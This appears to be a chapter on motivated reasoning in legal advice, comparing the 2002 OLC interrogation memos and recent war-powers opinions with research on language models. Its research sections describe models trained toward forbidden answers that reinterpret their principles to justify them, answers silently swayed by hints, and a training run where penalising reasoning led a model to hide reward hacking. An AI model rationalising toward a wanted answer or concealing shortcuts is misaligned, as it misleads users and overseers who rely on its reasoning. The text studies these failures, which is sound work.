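Motivated reasoning means building a case for a conclusion already chosen, by stressing what supports it and playing down the rest. The result can look like any other legal opinion. The Iraq Inquiry could compare Lord Goldsmith's first and last answers on Iraq because he put the first in writing before he changed his mind, but an adviser who starts from the wanted answer leaves no earlier one to compare. Among government lawyers, the best-documented example of motivated reasoning is the pair of opinions on interrogation that OLC issued on 1 August 2002.

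### The interrogation memoranda

The CIA was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda, and wanted approval for ten methods of making him talk. They included keeping him awake for days, shutting him in a small box and waterboarding him, which meant strapping him to a board and pouring water over a cloth on his face until he felt he was drowning. Under a federal statute, an American official who tortures a prisoner abroad can go to prison for 20 years. The statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering".

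John Yoo, a deputy in the office, drafted the opinions with a junior colleague, and Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed them. The general memorandum, addressed to the White House counsel, interpreted the statute. A second, classified memorandum to the CIA applied that interpretation and approved all ten methods.

Congress had not defined "severe pain", so Yoo looked elsewhere in federal law and found the phrase in statutes on health benefits. Under those statutes, a patient needs emergency treatment if the symptoms, "including severe pain", would make a sensible person fear serious damage to an organ or bodily function without prompt care. Yoo concluded in the memorandum that physical pain is severe only if it is as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". But the statutes list severe pain as a warning sign without defining how intense it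 must be, and an abscessed tooth can cause severe pain without any organ failing.

The statute also required that the act be "specifically intended" to cause severe pain, and courts have read such phrases in more than one way. Yoo and Bybee chose the narrowest reading, under which causing the pain must be the interrogator's precise objective. An interrogator who knew a method would cause severe pain, but used it to get information, would then lack the necessary intent. They conceded that a jury might infer intent from that knowledge. But interrogators nearly always want information, so this reading could excuse most of the torture the statute was meant to punish.

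Later in the memorandum, Yoo and Bybee made both definitions almost unnecessary by arguing that the president, as commander in chief, decides how to question enemy prisoners in wartime, and that Congress could not constitutionally use the torture statute to interfere. They added that an interrogator charged under the statute might plead necessity or self-defence.

The memorandum also does not cite the leading case against it, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them producing during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president who acts against the will of Congress has power at its "lowest ebb", and American lawyers ordinarily start from his concurrence when a president and a statute conflict. Neither opinion mentions *United States v. Lee* either, in which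 a federal appeals court in 1984 upheld a Texas deputy's conviction over what it called "water torture" of prisoners. Prosecutors had charged the deputy under civil rights law, so the case did not settle what the torture statute meant, but a client asking about waterboarding would have wanted to know about it.

An honest lawyer could have adopted one or two of these positions, and four coin tosses would all favour the client one time in sixteen, so the pattern alone proves little. The drafting history is stronger evidence. In July 2002 Michael Chertoff, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, refused to promise CIA officers in advance that nobody would prosecute them. Until then the drafts had contained no section on presidential power or on criminal defences. Yoo added both after a meeting at the White House on 16 July, and the department's ethics investigators later inferred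 that he did so to give the client indirectly the immunity that Chertoff had refused. Patrick Philbin, the deputy who reviewed the draft, told the investigators that he had advised cutting the section on presidential power, and recalled Yoo answering, "They want it in there."

### Objections, withdrawal and the ethics inquiry

Only a small group of lawyers at the Justice Department, the White House and the CIA saw the drafts. The State Department's lawyers, who knew most about the Convention against Torture that the statute implements, did not see them.

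Lawyers in the armed services encountered the same reasoning in January 2003, when Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld set up a working group on interrogation and OLC supplied its legal analysis. Between early February and early March, senior uniformed lawyers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps objected in writing. Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force warned that some of the harsher methods "on their face, amount to violations of domestic criminal law". Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler of the Marine Corps observed that OLC did not represent the services, so its opinion did not reflect concern for their members. Those members could face prosecution abroad, and worse treatment if an enemy captured them. OLC still completed a similar opinion for the Pentagon on 14 March.

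Jack Goldsmith, the law professor who later wrote about the "golden shield", took over OLC that October. In December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on the March opinion. In June 2004 he withdrew the general memorandum of August 2002, soon after it leaked to the press, but he did not withdraw the companion opinion that had approved the ten methods. In his memoir *The Terror Presidency* he called the borrowing from the health statutes "clumsy definitional arbitrage".

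OLC issued a replacement on 30 December 2004, signed by Daniel Levin. Levin rejected the organ-failure standard and dropped the argument about presidential power. Yet he wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standards. Yoo took this as proof that his answers had been right and that only the politics had changed. A less generous reading is that the conclusions never depended on the argument, since the office kept them after removing most of the argument.

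The Justice Department's internal ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, found in July 2009 that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by violating his duty to give "thorough, objective, and candid" advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official, rejected both findings. He agreed that the opinions had serious flaws and that both men had shown poor judgment. But misconduct required a breach of a known and unambiguous duty, and Margolis thought the ethics office had not identified one (OLC wrote down its rules of practice only later). He called it "a close question" whether Yoo had knowingly or recklessly misled the client, and attributed the opinions to Yoo's "extreme, albeit sincerely held, views of executive power".

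Bybee and Yoo have defended their work ever since. Bybee said in 2009 that he still believed the conclusions were "legally correct". Yoo argued in *War by Other Means* and elsewhere that the statute was vague, that no court had interpreted it, and that officials who feared another attack within months needed a clear line. Lawyers routinely look at how Congress has used the same words in other statutes. Yoo said that *Youngstown* concerned the seizure of private property at home, and that OLC under presidents of both parties had not applied it to the conduct of war.

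This defence is partly right. Nobody could have looked up the right answer, and Yoo had published broad views of presidential power before anyone in the White House asked for an opinion. Urgency can also explain a missing case or a badly chosen analogy, but not why the mistakes so consistently favoured the client. The best version of the defence, that each argument was respectable, relies on the plausible-defence standard. But the memorandum presented those arguments as the law and did not warn CIA readers that most specialists would dispute them.

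Margolis's finding of sincerity does not settle whether the reasoning was motivated, because people who reason towards a conclusion they want usually believe what they write. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) draws the same distinction for language models. A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, but it can still be motivated if that process was biased towards a predetermined answer.

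### Training a model towards a forbidden answer

Howe and Carroll trained a model to favour one kind of answer and then gave it written principles that forbade such answers. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. One version learned to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank. Four others each learned a preference that was harmless in itself: for the safe option in a gamble, for the risky option, for a reward now, or for a larger reward later.

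During training, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, each with its reasoning and a final answer, and a scoring program rated them. The researchers used the top response as a good example and the bottom one as a bad example, and adjusted the model to make responses like the good one more likely. They went through the questions ten times. They did not reward or punish the model for how it reasoned.

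They then tested each version on about 60 questions it had not seen. This time the prompt included a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to what the model had just learned. For example, the version trained to take money now received principles favouring long-term benefit. The model had to write what it believed the right response was, then work through the principles one by one, and then answer.

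As training went on, every version followed its constitution less often. The models usually reinterpreted the principles rather than openly rejecting them. A model trained to prefer immediate rewards had to weigh a principle of helpfulness and a principle of creating value. It read helpfulness as a reason to recommend the quick reward, and discounted the larger, later one because "I may not even need it in a year". Another model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so lead to action against racism. Yoo did something similar with the health statutes when he treated an authority that favored no particular conclusion as support for the one already chosen.

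The gambling task gives the clearest evidence that the conclusion drove the reasoning. One version of the model had learned to choose the safe option and another the risky one, and each received principles that required the opposite choice. Both justified the choice they had been trained to make. If they were merely bad at applying principles, we would not expect their errors to match their training each time.

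To measure this across thousands of responses, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). By its ratings, motivated reasoning rose during training in all five tasks. One of the researchers then rated 50 of the responses by hand. The researcher and the model gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, though in one case one gave a 1 and the other a 5. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 or 0.86 depending on where they divided the scale. That is high for a judgement of this kind, but all 50 responses came from one task at one stage of training, and the only human rater was one of the researchers.

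Motivated reasoning of this kind can also persuade a weaker reviewer to pass an answer that the reviewer would otherwise have rejected.

Asking a model for its conclusion before its analysis invites it to work backwards, so the order of the prompt may have encouraged the problem. Howe and Carroll therefore also told the models simply to follow the principles rigorously. The models then followed them more often, but in most tasks they still did so less as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, with training data that always rewarded the forbidden behaviour. No developer would knowingly do that, and they leave open whether a model would learn the same habit if only 5% of its training examples rewarded it.

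An AI legal adviser could still face a milder form of the conflict. Its developer will have trained it to satisfy users, which is the source of sycophancy, and a ministry may then add an instruction to give impartial advice. If the adviser tries to please the commander anyway, it may cite that instruction in its reasoning. For instance, it might write that impartiality requires giving proper weight to the commander's military judgement, and approve the strike on that basis.

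### Answers that change with a hint

Howe and Carroll knew which answer their models would lean towards because they had trained them. The user of an ordinary model has no such knowledge, and if a commander hopes for an approval and gets one, the text may not reveal whether the hope had any influence. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) separate the two possibilities with a paired test, using multiple-choice questions and a hint that favours one option. They then sort the hinted answers into three categories. If the hint favours "lawful", the categories work like this:

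| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Resistant | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Aligned | Lawful | Lawful |

Motivated and aligned answers look the same to a user who sees only the hinted conversation, because in both the model chooses the favoured option and gives reasons for it.

The researchers tested three small open-weight models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on questions about general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. They hinted at every option in turn, so most hints were misleading. One type of hint attributed the suggested answer to an expert. Another presented it as the model's own earlier reply and asked the model to explain it. A third hid it in a tag like those software uses to label data.

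The models gave motivated answers most often when asked to explain an answer they had supposedly given, and least often when the hint was a hidden tag. They resisted hints most often on algebra, where a calculation can contradict the hint, and less often on common sense questions, which constrain the answer less. In this respect, much of the law on the use of force is closer to common sense than to algebra. A staff officer who tells the model to draft the reasons for a decision the command has already taken is giving it something close to the most effective hint.

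Mirtaheri and Belkin found few cases where the model switched to an option that the hint did not favour. Such switches would have happened often if the model were merely unstable. The label "motivated" is a little harsh for some of the answers that followed a hint, because an expert's opinion is evidence and a sensible person might defer to it. The fault is that the model gives other reasons and doesn't mention the expert, so the reader can't ask who the expert was. For the expert and tag hints, the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

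Like Duszenko, they then trained classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity, in this case to predict which category an answer would fall into. Before a model had written any of its reasoning, the probes could distinguish motivated answers from the others with a score of 65% to 82%, depending on the model, the subject and the hint. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated answer above a randomly chosen answer of another kind, so guessing would score 50%.

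Telling motivated answers from aligned ones matters most in practice. On that task, a probe run before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a separate model given the finished reasoning. A probe run at the end did better than GPT-5 nano for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. On one science question, Qwen switched from option A to option B after a hidden tag favoured B, and its explanation did not mention the tag. GPT-5 nano classified the answer as unmotivated, while the probe gave it a score of 0.95 for being motivated.

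Another set of probes was used to identify which option the hint had favoured. On general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe on one of Qwen's middle layers was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near chance (25%) midway, then rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the hint was almost as easy to recover when the model went on to reject it, so a probe's success does not show that the hint determined the answer.

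These results seem to conflict with Duszenko's, described in the previous section, where the pull towards the user's answer was not visible at the start and grew during the reasoning. The two experiments used different models, prompts and kinds of probe, which may explain the difference. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early scores are also well short of certainty, and their probes improved once the reasoning was complete, so a model may begin with a leaning and settle on it as it reasons.

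A military customer could not easily use this method today. A probe requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not normally give users of their commercial models. Training the probe takes hundreds or thousands of questions, each put to the model with and without a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested only multiple-choice questions with explicit hints, whereas in a headquarters the hint may be spread over a whole file, in which every annex is written as if the operation will go ahead.

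### Instructions to take a side

Lawyers often reason towards a conclusion openly, because a client pays them to. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) asked whether language models do the same when given a legal role. They took 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law, and had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarise every decision four times. For criminal cases, each model wrote once as a judge, once as a prosecutor, once as defence counsel and once with no role. Two other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, marked which items helped the defence (or the plaintiff, in private law), and checked which items each summary kept.

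Summaries written for advocates generally left out more facts than those written for a judge or for nobody in particular. It is less clear whether the omissions favoured the client. In the criminal cases, defence summaries kept facts that helped the defence more often than facts that hurt it, but only by one to four percentage points, depending on the evaluator. Summaries written for nobody in particular favoured the defence by nearly five points, more than the defence summaries did. In the private law cases, the two evaluators disagreed about whether the plaintiff's summaries favoured the plaintiff.

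Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases and saw a much stronger slant. They rated all of o1's defence summaries as favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. Their agreement was moderate in criminal law and only fair in private law. They may have been responding to emphasis and argument, which a count of facts would miss, but ten cases are too few to be sure.

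The prompts limit what this can show about motivated reasoning. Cho and colleagues told the model acting as defence counsel to set out the arguments supporting its client and rebut the likely replies, so a one-sided summary was a correct response. The model acting as prosecutor was told, in line with Swiss law, to consider evidence on both sides, and its summaries were closer to a judge's. The risk is that a commander loses track of which role the model was given. A staff officer may ask for the case in favour of a strike, receive a competent brief, and pass it up the chain as "the legal assessment". Cho and colleagues also warn that a model could infer the user's role from earlier conversations and slant its summaries without being told to. They did not test this, but a chatbot on a military network could easily infer which side its user is on.

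### Human motives that models do not share

People who reason towards a wanted conclusion often do so because they belong to a group. Political scientists can strengthen the effect by reminding people of their party, or weaken it by telling them they will have to justify their opinions. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of this effect on ten language models. The original studies involved 8,558 people. The models received the same information and reminders as those people, then rated their support for policies such as an energy law or drilling for oil.

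The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. The researchers compared people and models with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of results rank the conditions in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. No model had a strong positive correlation with people in any study. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one study, and the same model scored −0.26 in another. Many models also declined to answer, so only three of the ten gave enough answers for a comparison in all four studies. The models that reason before answering declined more often than the others.

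A reminder about party loyalty may have little effect on a model that has no party. In a rerun of one study, giving some of the models a demographic profile did not produce the human pattern either. The models were mostly small or old, and the researchers analysed numerical ratings rather than the reasoning behind them, so they would have missed a tendency that appeared only in the arguments. Still, their result is a reason to be wary of using what is known about people to predict how a model will behave under pressure. For example, the prospect of defending an opinion before a parliamentary committee might steady a human lawyer but have no effect on an AI adviser.

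### Punishing what the model admits

A developer who sees a model write "the commander wants this approved, so I will look for a basis" might be tempted to train it never to write that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning as well. This happened in a small training run, separate from any released model. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, as when a program passes its tests by recognising them.

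Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less in the first run.

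The tasks did not involve law, and taking a shortcut in a graded exercise differs from slanting the reading of a statute. Still, a ministry could cause the same damage by trying to make its adviser's reasoning look impartial. If it penalized the adviser for every mention of the commander's wishes, reviewers would lose their most useful warning, and the adviser might keep approving the operations.

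### How far the comparison with lawyers goes

The memorandum and the models are most alike in their methods. Yoo and Bybee gave a borrowed phrase a meaning it did not have in its source, and Howe and Carroll's models did much the same with their principles. The memorandum never mentions *Youngstown*, just as some hinted answers never mention the hint. In each case, a reader who checks only whether the argument is coherent will probably accept it. The reader has to know what is missing. For the memorandum, that required knowledge of constitutional law, and for the hinted answers it requires the answer to the same question asked without the hint.

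The causes differ more. Yoo had convictions, a client in the White House and the recent memory of the September 11 attacks, and historians can argue about how much each mattered. In the experiments, the cause was a reward or a line in a prompt that the researchers had added and could remove, which makes models easier to study.

Human lawyers can also face consequences for their work. Yoo and Bybee spent years under investigation, and although Margolis spared them a referral to their state bars, other lawyers in the office could see that such an opinion might damage its author's career. A model has no career to protect, but its developer can retrain it. Retraining may be a more reliable remedy than shame, but somebody has to notice the fault first. In 2003, service lawyers with their own training and clients noticed it when they read OLC's reasoning and disagreed with it. If the same model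 advised the command, its headquarters and the ministry, all three might repeat the same error and take their agreement as confirmation.

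## Supplying the facts and the law that decide the question

The service lawyers who objected in 2003 could find the faults in OLC's argument by reading it. But a lawyer can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer if the client supplied a false fact or a doubtful legal conclusion as a premise. Suppose a commander tells an adviser that the men in a farmhouse are enemy fighters, that no civilians live there and that the country is at war with the men's organisation. Almost any lawyer would then approve a strike on the farmhouse and would be applying the law properly, but the commander's three statements would have decided the answer.

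Supplying the facts and the law is harder to recognise as pressure than repeating a question, because advisers do need facts from the people they serve. But an assertion without evidence gives the adviser little reason to change an answer. A legal conclusion phrased as a fact, such as "these men are combatants", may give no reason at all, because it is part of what the adviser is supposed to work out.

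Suppose an operation is lawful only if four statements are all true, and the adviser thinks each is 80% likely, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is 41% (0.8^4), so the adviser would conclude that the operation is probably unlawful. If the commander tells the adviser to take two of the statements as given, the chance rises to 64% (0.8^2), and the adviser would conclude that the operation is probably lawful, despite having learned nothing new about it.

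### The opinion on the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. By the end of September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026).

A federal judge in New York is hearing a lawsuit over OLC's opinion on the strikes, and *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026) gives the sequence of events. On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Hegseth ordered the military to carry out lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring it to identify anyone on board first. OLC issued its opinion on 5 September, three days after the first strike. It may have given oral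 advice before then, as it did before the raid on Venezuela that winter.

The government has not published the opinion, so outsiders know its argument mostly from people who have read it and talked to journalists. According to The New York Times, the opinion opens with a long account of claims from the White House that the cartels are trying to kill Americans and destabilise the region, and that they sell drugs to pay for violence. OLC reportedly accepted that, based on those claims, the president could determine that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. The rest of the argument follows fairly easily from that determination, because in an armed conflict a state may attack the enemy's fighters without trying to arrest them first. If drugs pay for the enemy's weapons, a government lawyer can also argue that a boat full of cocaine is a military target.

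Without an armed conflict, the same boat is a matter for the coast guard, which can stop it and arrest the crew. International courts generally find an armed conflict between a state and a group only if the group is organised enough to fight as an armed force and the violence between the two is intense enough. A lawyer reviewing the strikes from the beginning would therefore want to know which group a boat belonged to, who commanded that group, when the group had attacked the United States and how anyone knew that the crew were members. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* argues that there was no armed attack and that none of the groups is an organised force in sustained fighting with the United States, which makes the crews criminal suspects at worst. That is a critic's analysis, but it differs from OLC's mainly in its starting premises.

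In November 2025 the Former JAGs Working Group, an association of former military lawyers, issued a statement on the reported killing of survivors after the first strike. The group did not have to settle the disputed question of whether there was an armed conflict. It reasoned that killing helpless survivors was a war crime if there was one and murder if there was not, so the order was unlawful either way. The same method doesn't settle whether the first strike was lawful, because a strike on an enemy fighter might be lawful and a strike on a smuggler is not. That answer depends on the premise that there was an armed conflict, which the White House supplied.

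NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Caribbean, had objected in August that the planned strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose those involved to prosecution. More senior officials, including lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), reportedly overruled the objection. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew of the operations, at Southern Command or elsewhere, had raised concerns with lawyers in the chain of command about the strikes carried out up to then. The two accounts may not contradict each other, since the reported objection came before the first strike. NBC relied on unnamed sources, and no public document has settled the point.

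### The lawsuit for the text

The American Civil Liberties Union and two other organisations asked for the opinion in October 2025 under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. The administration has argued that national security prevents the opinion's release, according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026).

On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for keeping the opinion secret, the privileges for lawyers' advice to clients and for internal deliberation. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), the judge found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes. The privilege for communications with the president might still protect the whole text. The government can lose that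 privilege by circulating a document too widely, so Engelmayer ordered it to show the court, in private, who had seen the opinion. The government asked him to withdraw that part of the order, arguing that sharing the text within the executive branch could never waive the privilege. On 27 October Engelmayer refused and called each of its arguments "baseless". The opinion was still secret then, although members of Congress had been able to read it and some had criticised its reasoning.

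The finding about "effective law" matters here because officers down the chain of command have to rely on OLC's opinion. If the public accounts are accurate, OLC relied on the White House for the premise that a conflict exists, and the Pentagon relied on OLC. An officer who asks whether the country is really at war with the cartels can be told that the Justice Department has settled the question, although the department may only have assumed the facts on which the answer depends.

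### What OLC took from the president on Venezuela

OLC's opinion on Venezuela shows more clearly how this works, because the public can read much of it. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas and took him to the United States for prosecution. The Justice Department released a heavily redacted copy of the opinion ten days later, according to Lawfare's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had signed it on 23 December 2025 and addressed it to the legal adviser of the National Security Council.

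The White House had already narrowed the question, which Gaiser describes in *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* as whether "consistent with domestic law" the president could order troops to help remove Maduro by force. That wording left out the United Nations Charter, which forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Gaiser discussed international law in places but reached no definitive conclusion on whether the raid would break it. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* points out that the Office of Legal Counsel normally answers only the questions the White House chooses to ask, on the facts the White House chooses to present.

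Gaiser gave the advice on the facts "as explained to us on December 22, 2025", the day before signing. Some of the premises came from earlier OLC opinions on several operations against the cartels, whose analysis, Gaiser wrote, "we adopt rather than repeat". A reader of the public opinion therefore cannot check everything it depends on. In an aside defending the boat strikes, Gaiser wrote that the law of armed conflict permits killing civilians who take a direct part in hostilities "by assisting in war-sustaining activities". Charlie Trumbull and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, called this deeply troubling. Civilians do lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting, but lawyers have usually argued about war-sustaining activity as a reason to attack objects, such as oil wells that fund an army. Trumbull and Schmitt note that Gaiser's reading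 would also let an enemy target American civilians who make weapons.

The president could send troops without a vote of Congress only if the operation served an important national interest and was small enough not to count as war "in a constitutional sense". Just Security examines how OLC handled the facts on both points. The administration had accused Maduro of leading the Cartel de los Soles, a supposed network of corrupt officers, and of flooding the United States with drugs. Gaiser wrote that Maduro "could be described as its de facto leader", but also that the intelligence agencies had struggled to corroborate reports that Maduro personally directed the trafficking. The opinion cites two Drug Enforcement Administration reports for the leadership claim, but neither lists Maduro among the important members, and one names somebody else as leader.

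The opinion contains more concessions like this. The intelligence on Maduro's ties to the supposed armed conflict was "somewhat contradictory". OLC had seen no intelligence that weapons in Venezuela would imminently be used against the United States, and commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to their forces.

Intelligence agencies can come under pressure to change their assessments before a lawyer sees them, so a lawyer who insists on seeing one still depends on whoever could get it changed. Earlier in 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the American intelligence agencies, judged that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The administration had claimed the opposite to justify deportations. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the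 NIC's Intelligence Assessment* examines a request from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that the council revise its assessment.

### Leaving the legal question to the client

The strangest premise concerned the risk of escalation into a larger war, which OLC has long treated as a reason to involve Congress. The risk here was considerable, since Gaiser expected ground troops, a preparatory bombardment and up to 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. The lawyers asked what would happen if many Americans died or if Venezuela fell into disorder. Officials "assured" them that there was no contingency plan for either. Gaiser then left both possibilities out of the analysis, apparently because he considered an unplanned war to be outside the operation.

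As Just Security observes, the Venezuela opinion rewards officials for not planning. A 2018 OLC opinion on air strikes in Syria had counted planning in favour, because the military had taken steps to keep the conflict from spreading. A staff officer who learns from the Venezuela opinion could help the lawyers approve an operation by not writing down what might go wrong.

OLC also left part of the legal question to the president. In a 1994 opinion, it had concluded that sending troops to Haiti would not be a war in the constitutional sense. Gaiser concluded only that the president "could reasonably conclude" that the raid would fall short of one. In a passage quoted by the Californian broadcaster KEYT, he wrote that the president "could reasonably make the determinations necessary to order Absolute Resolve", the name of the operation.

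Gaiser's wording is closer to a plausible defence than to a best view of the law, and it leaves the legal conclusion to the president. The president can then cite OLC's opinion as legal approval, and OLC can cite the president's determination, so neither has clearly taken responsibility for deciding whether Congress had to vote.

### Maurer's criticism

Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, objects to the law that OLC supplied to itself. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean statements made without concern for whether they are true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever serves the purpose, which may happen to be correct.

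Maurer's main evidence is the citations. Gaiser wrote that the Constitution defines the president's authority to order the operation, but he then relied on two earlier OLC opinions, on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, without citing the Constitution's text or a court decision on war powers. He cited three OLC opinions for the claim that the president deserves "considerable deference" on whether military force is needed to support law enforcement. He cited a 1989 OLC opinion, but not the statute, for the claim that a law restricting the use of troops as police does not apply abroad. Maurer lists *Youngstown*, the case that Yoo and Bybee left out in 2002, among the precedents OLC could have used when it argued that Congress had accepted the practice by continuing to fund it.

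An office can properly cite its own past opinions. OLC's best-practice memorandum calls for giving them great weight, and consistency protects clients from lawyers who change their minds with each administration. But the opinions cited have to resemble the new case, and Maurer complains that Gaiser seldom explained why they did. OLC had approved bombing Libya in 2011 partly because no ground invasion would follow, and sending troops to Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombing would come first. The Venezuela raid involved both bombing and ground troops. OLC could approve it, though neither precedent supports it very well, by relying on what each one allowed and passing over the condition attached.

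Maurer also thinks the circumstances made a careful answer unlikely. OLC had one day between the briefing it mentions and the signed opinion, and nothing in the text suggests that specialists in the law of armed conflict reviewed the opinion. The lawyers knew that the military had been planning the raid for months, and they knew what the president wanted. Maurer infers that their main aim was to provide a plausible account quickly. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, and oral advice may have begun well before 22 December. Maurer concedes that much of the opinion is not bullshit and that its conclusions may be right. He also credits Gaiser with admitting gaps in the evidence, which is more than Yoo and Bybee did.

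### The case for deferring to the president

The government has a reasonable argument for working this way. OLC has a couple of dozen lawyers and no spies, satellites or investigators. If the president, with the whole intelligence system to draw on, finds that a foreign group threatens the country, those lawyers are badly placed to disagree. Just Security, which is critical of the opinion, quotes scholars including a former head of OLC who similarly say the office is almost certainly in no position to "second-guess presidential claims about the national interest".

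Courts have deferred to the president too. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court held that it was for President Lincoln to decide whether the Southern rebellion was serious enough to justify measures of war. Voters can also remove a president who gets such a judgement wrong, but they can't remove a deputy at OLC. And if an opinion states its assumptions and the facts turn out to be different, neither its approval nor, strictly, the protection from prosecution covers what happened.

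The government could point to specific reasons for the Venezuela operation. JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* lists the severity of Maduro's alleged crimes, intelligence on weapons caches, risks to the region and humanitarian conditions in the country. In a passage quoted by Newsday, Gaiser argued that the armed resistance expected in Caracas was itself a reason to send soldiers with the law enforcement officers. The forecast of a short operation was right this time, as the raid was over within hours.

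This argument is strongest for facts that the president is better placed to know, such as how many missiles a country has. It is weaker when the people with the evidence disagree with the president, because the lawyer is then deferring to rank rather than knowledge. The intelligence agencies, for example, doubted the president's account of Maduro's role in the drug trade. The argument is weakest for statements such as "we are in an armed conflict" or "this is not a war", which apply a legal test to facts. Lincoln's judgement concerned armies that everybody could see. A president who says that drug smuggling is an armed attack is making a legal claim, which a lawyer has the means and the training to check.

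### Models that accept the client's story

The best experimental evidence on how models treat a client's premises comes from civilian law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 461 published court cases, 264 from China and 197 from the United States. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believed them, in the client's own words, and another as the court had found them. The two versions differed on about two-thirds of the facts.

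A second model played the client and was given only the client's version of the facts. The model under test played the lawyer, sent the client up to ten questions or comments, and then wrote a legal memorandum. A panel of three other models scored the work against both versions of the facts, and any judge from the same company as the lawyer model was excluded. Human experts agreed with the panel on 95.5% of 422 sampled decisions about whether the lawyer had asked the right questions and dealt with the right issues.

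The two most important scores here are fact coverage and fact resolution. Coverage measures how many of the relevant facts the model brought out. Resolution measures whether the memorandum treated those facts correctly, for example by saying that a claim was disputed, unproven or legally irrelevant. A model with low scores on both interviewed poorly. A model with high coverage and low resolution brought out the facts but mostly repeated what it was told, so Zhang and colleagues treat that gap as a sign of sycophancy. A third score, fidelity, measures whether the conversation supports the memorandum's claims.

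GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. It covered 84% of the facts but resolved only 58% of them, and dealt properly with 54% of the legal issues. Its overall score for legal reasoning, the average of the last two figures, was 0.562. Grok 4.1 Fast had the third-highest coverage, 81%, behind two versions of GPT, but resolved only 44% of the facts. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, came last. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may well do better.

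In one case the client claimed that an employer had underpaid their year-end bonus by treating them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about the contract, the bonus rules, the job change and the salary records. It covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in its memorandum, so its fidelity score was a perfect 1.000. But its fact resolution was 0.100, and it dealt properly with none of the legal issues.

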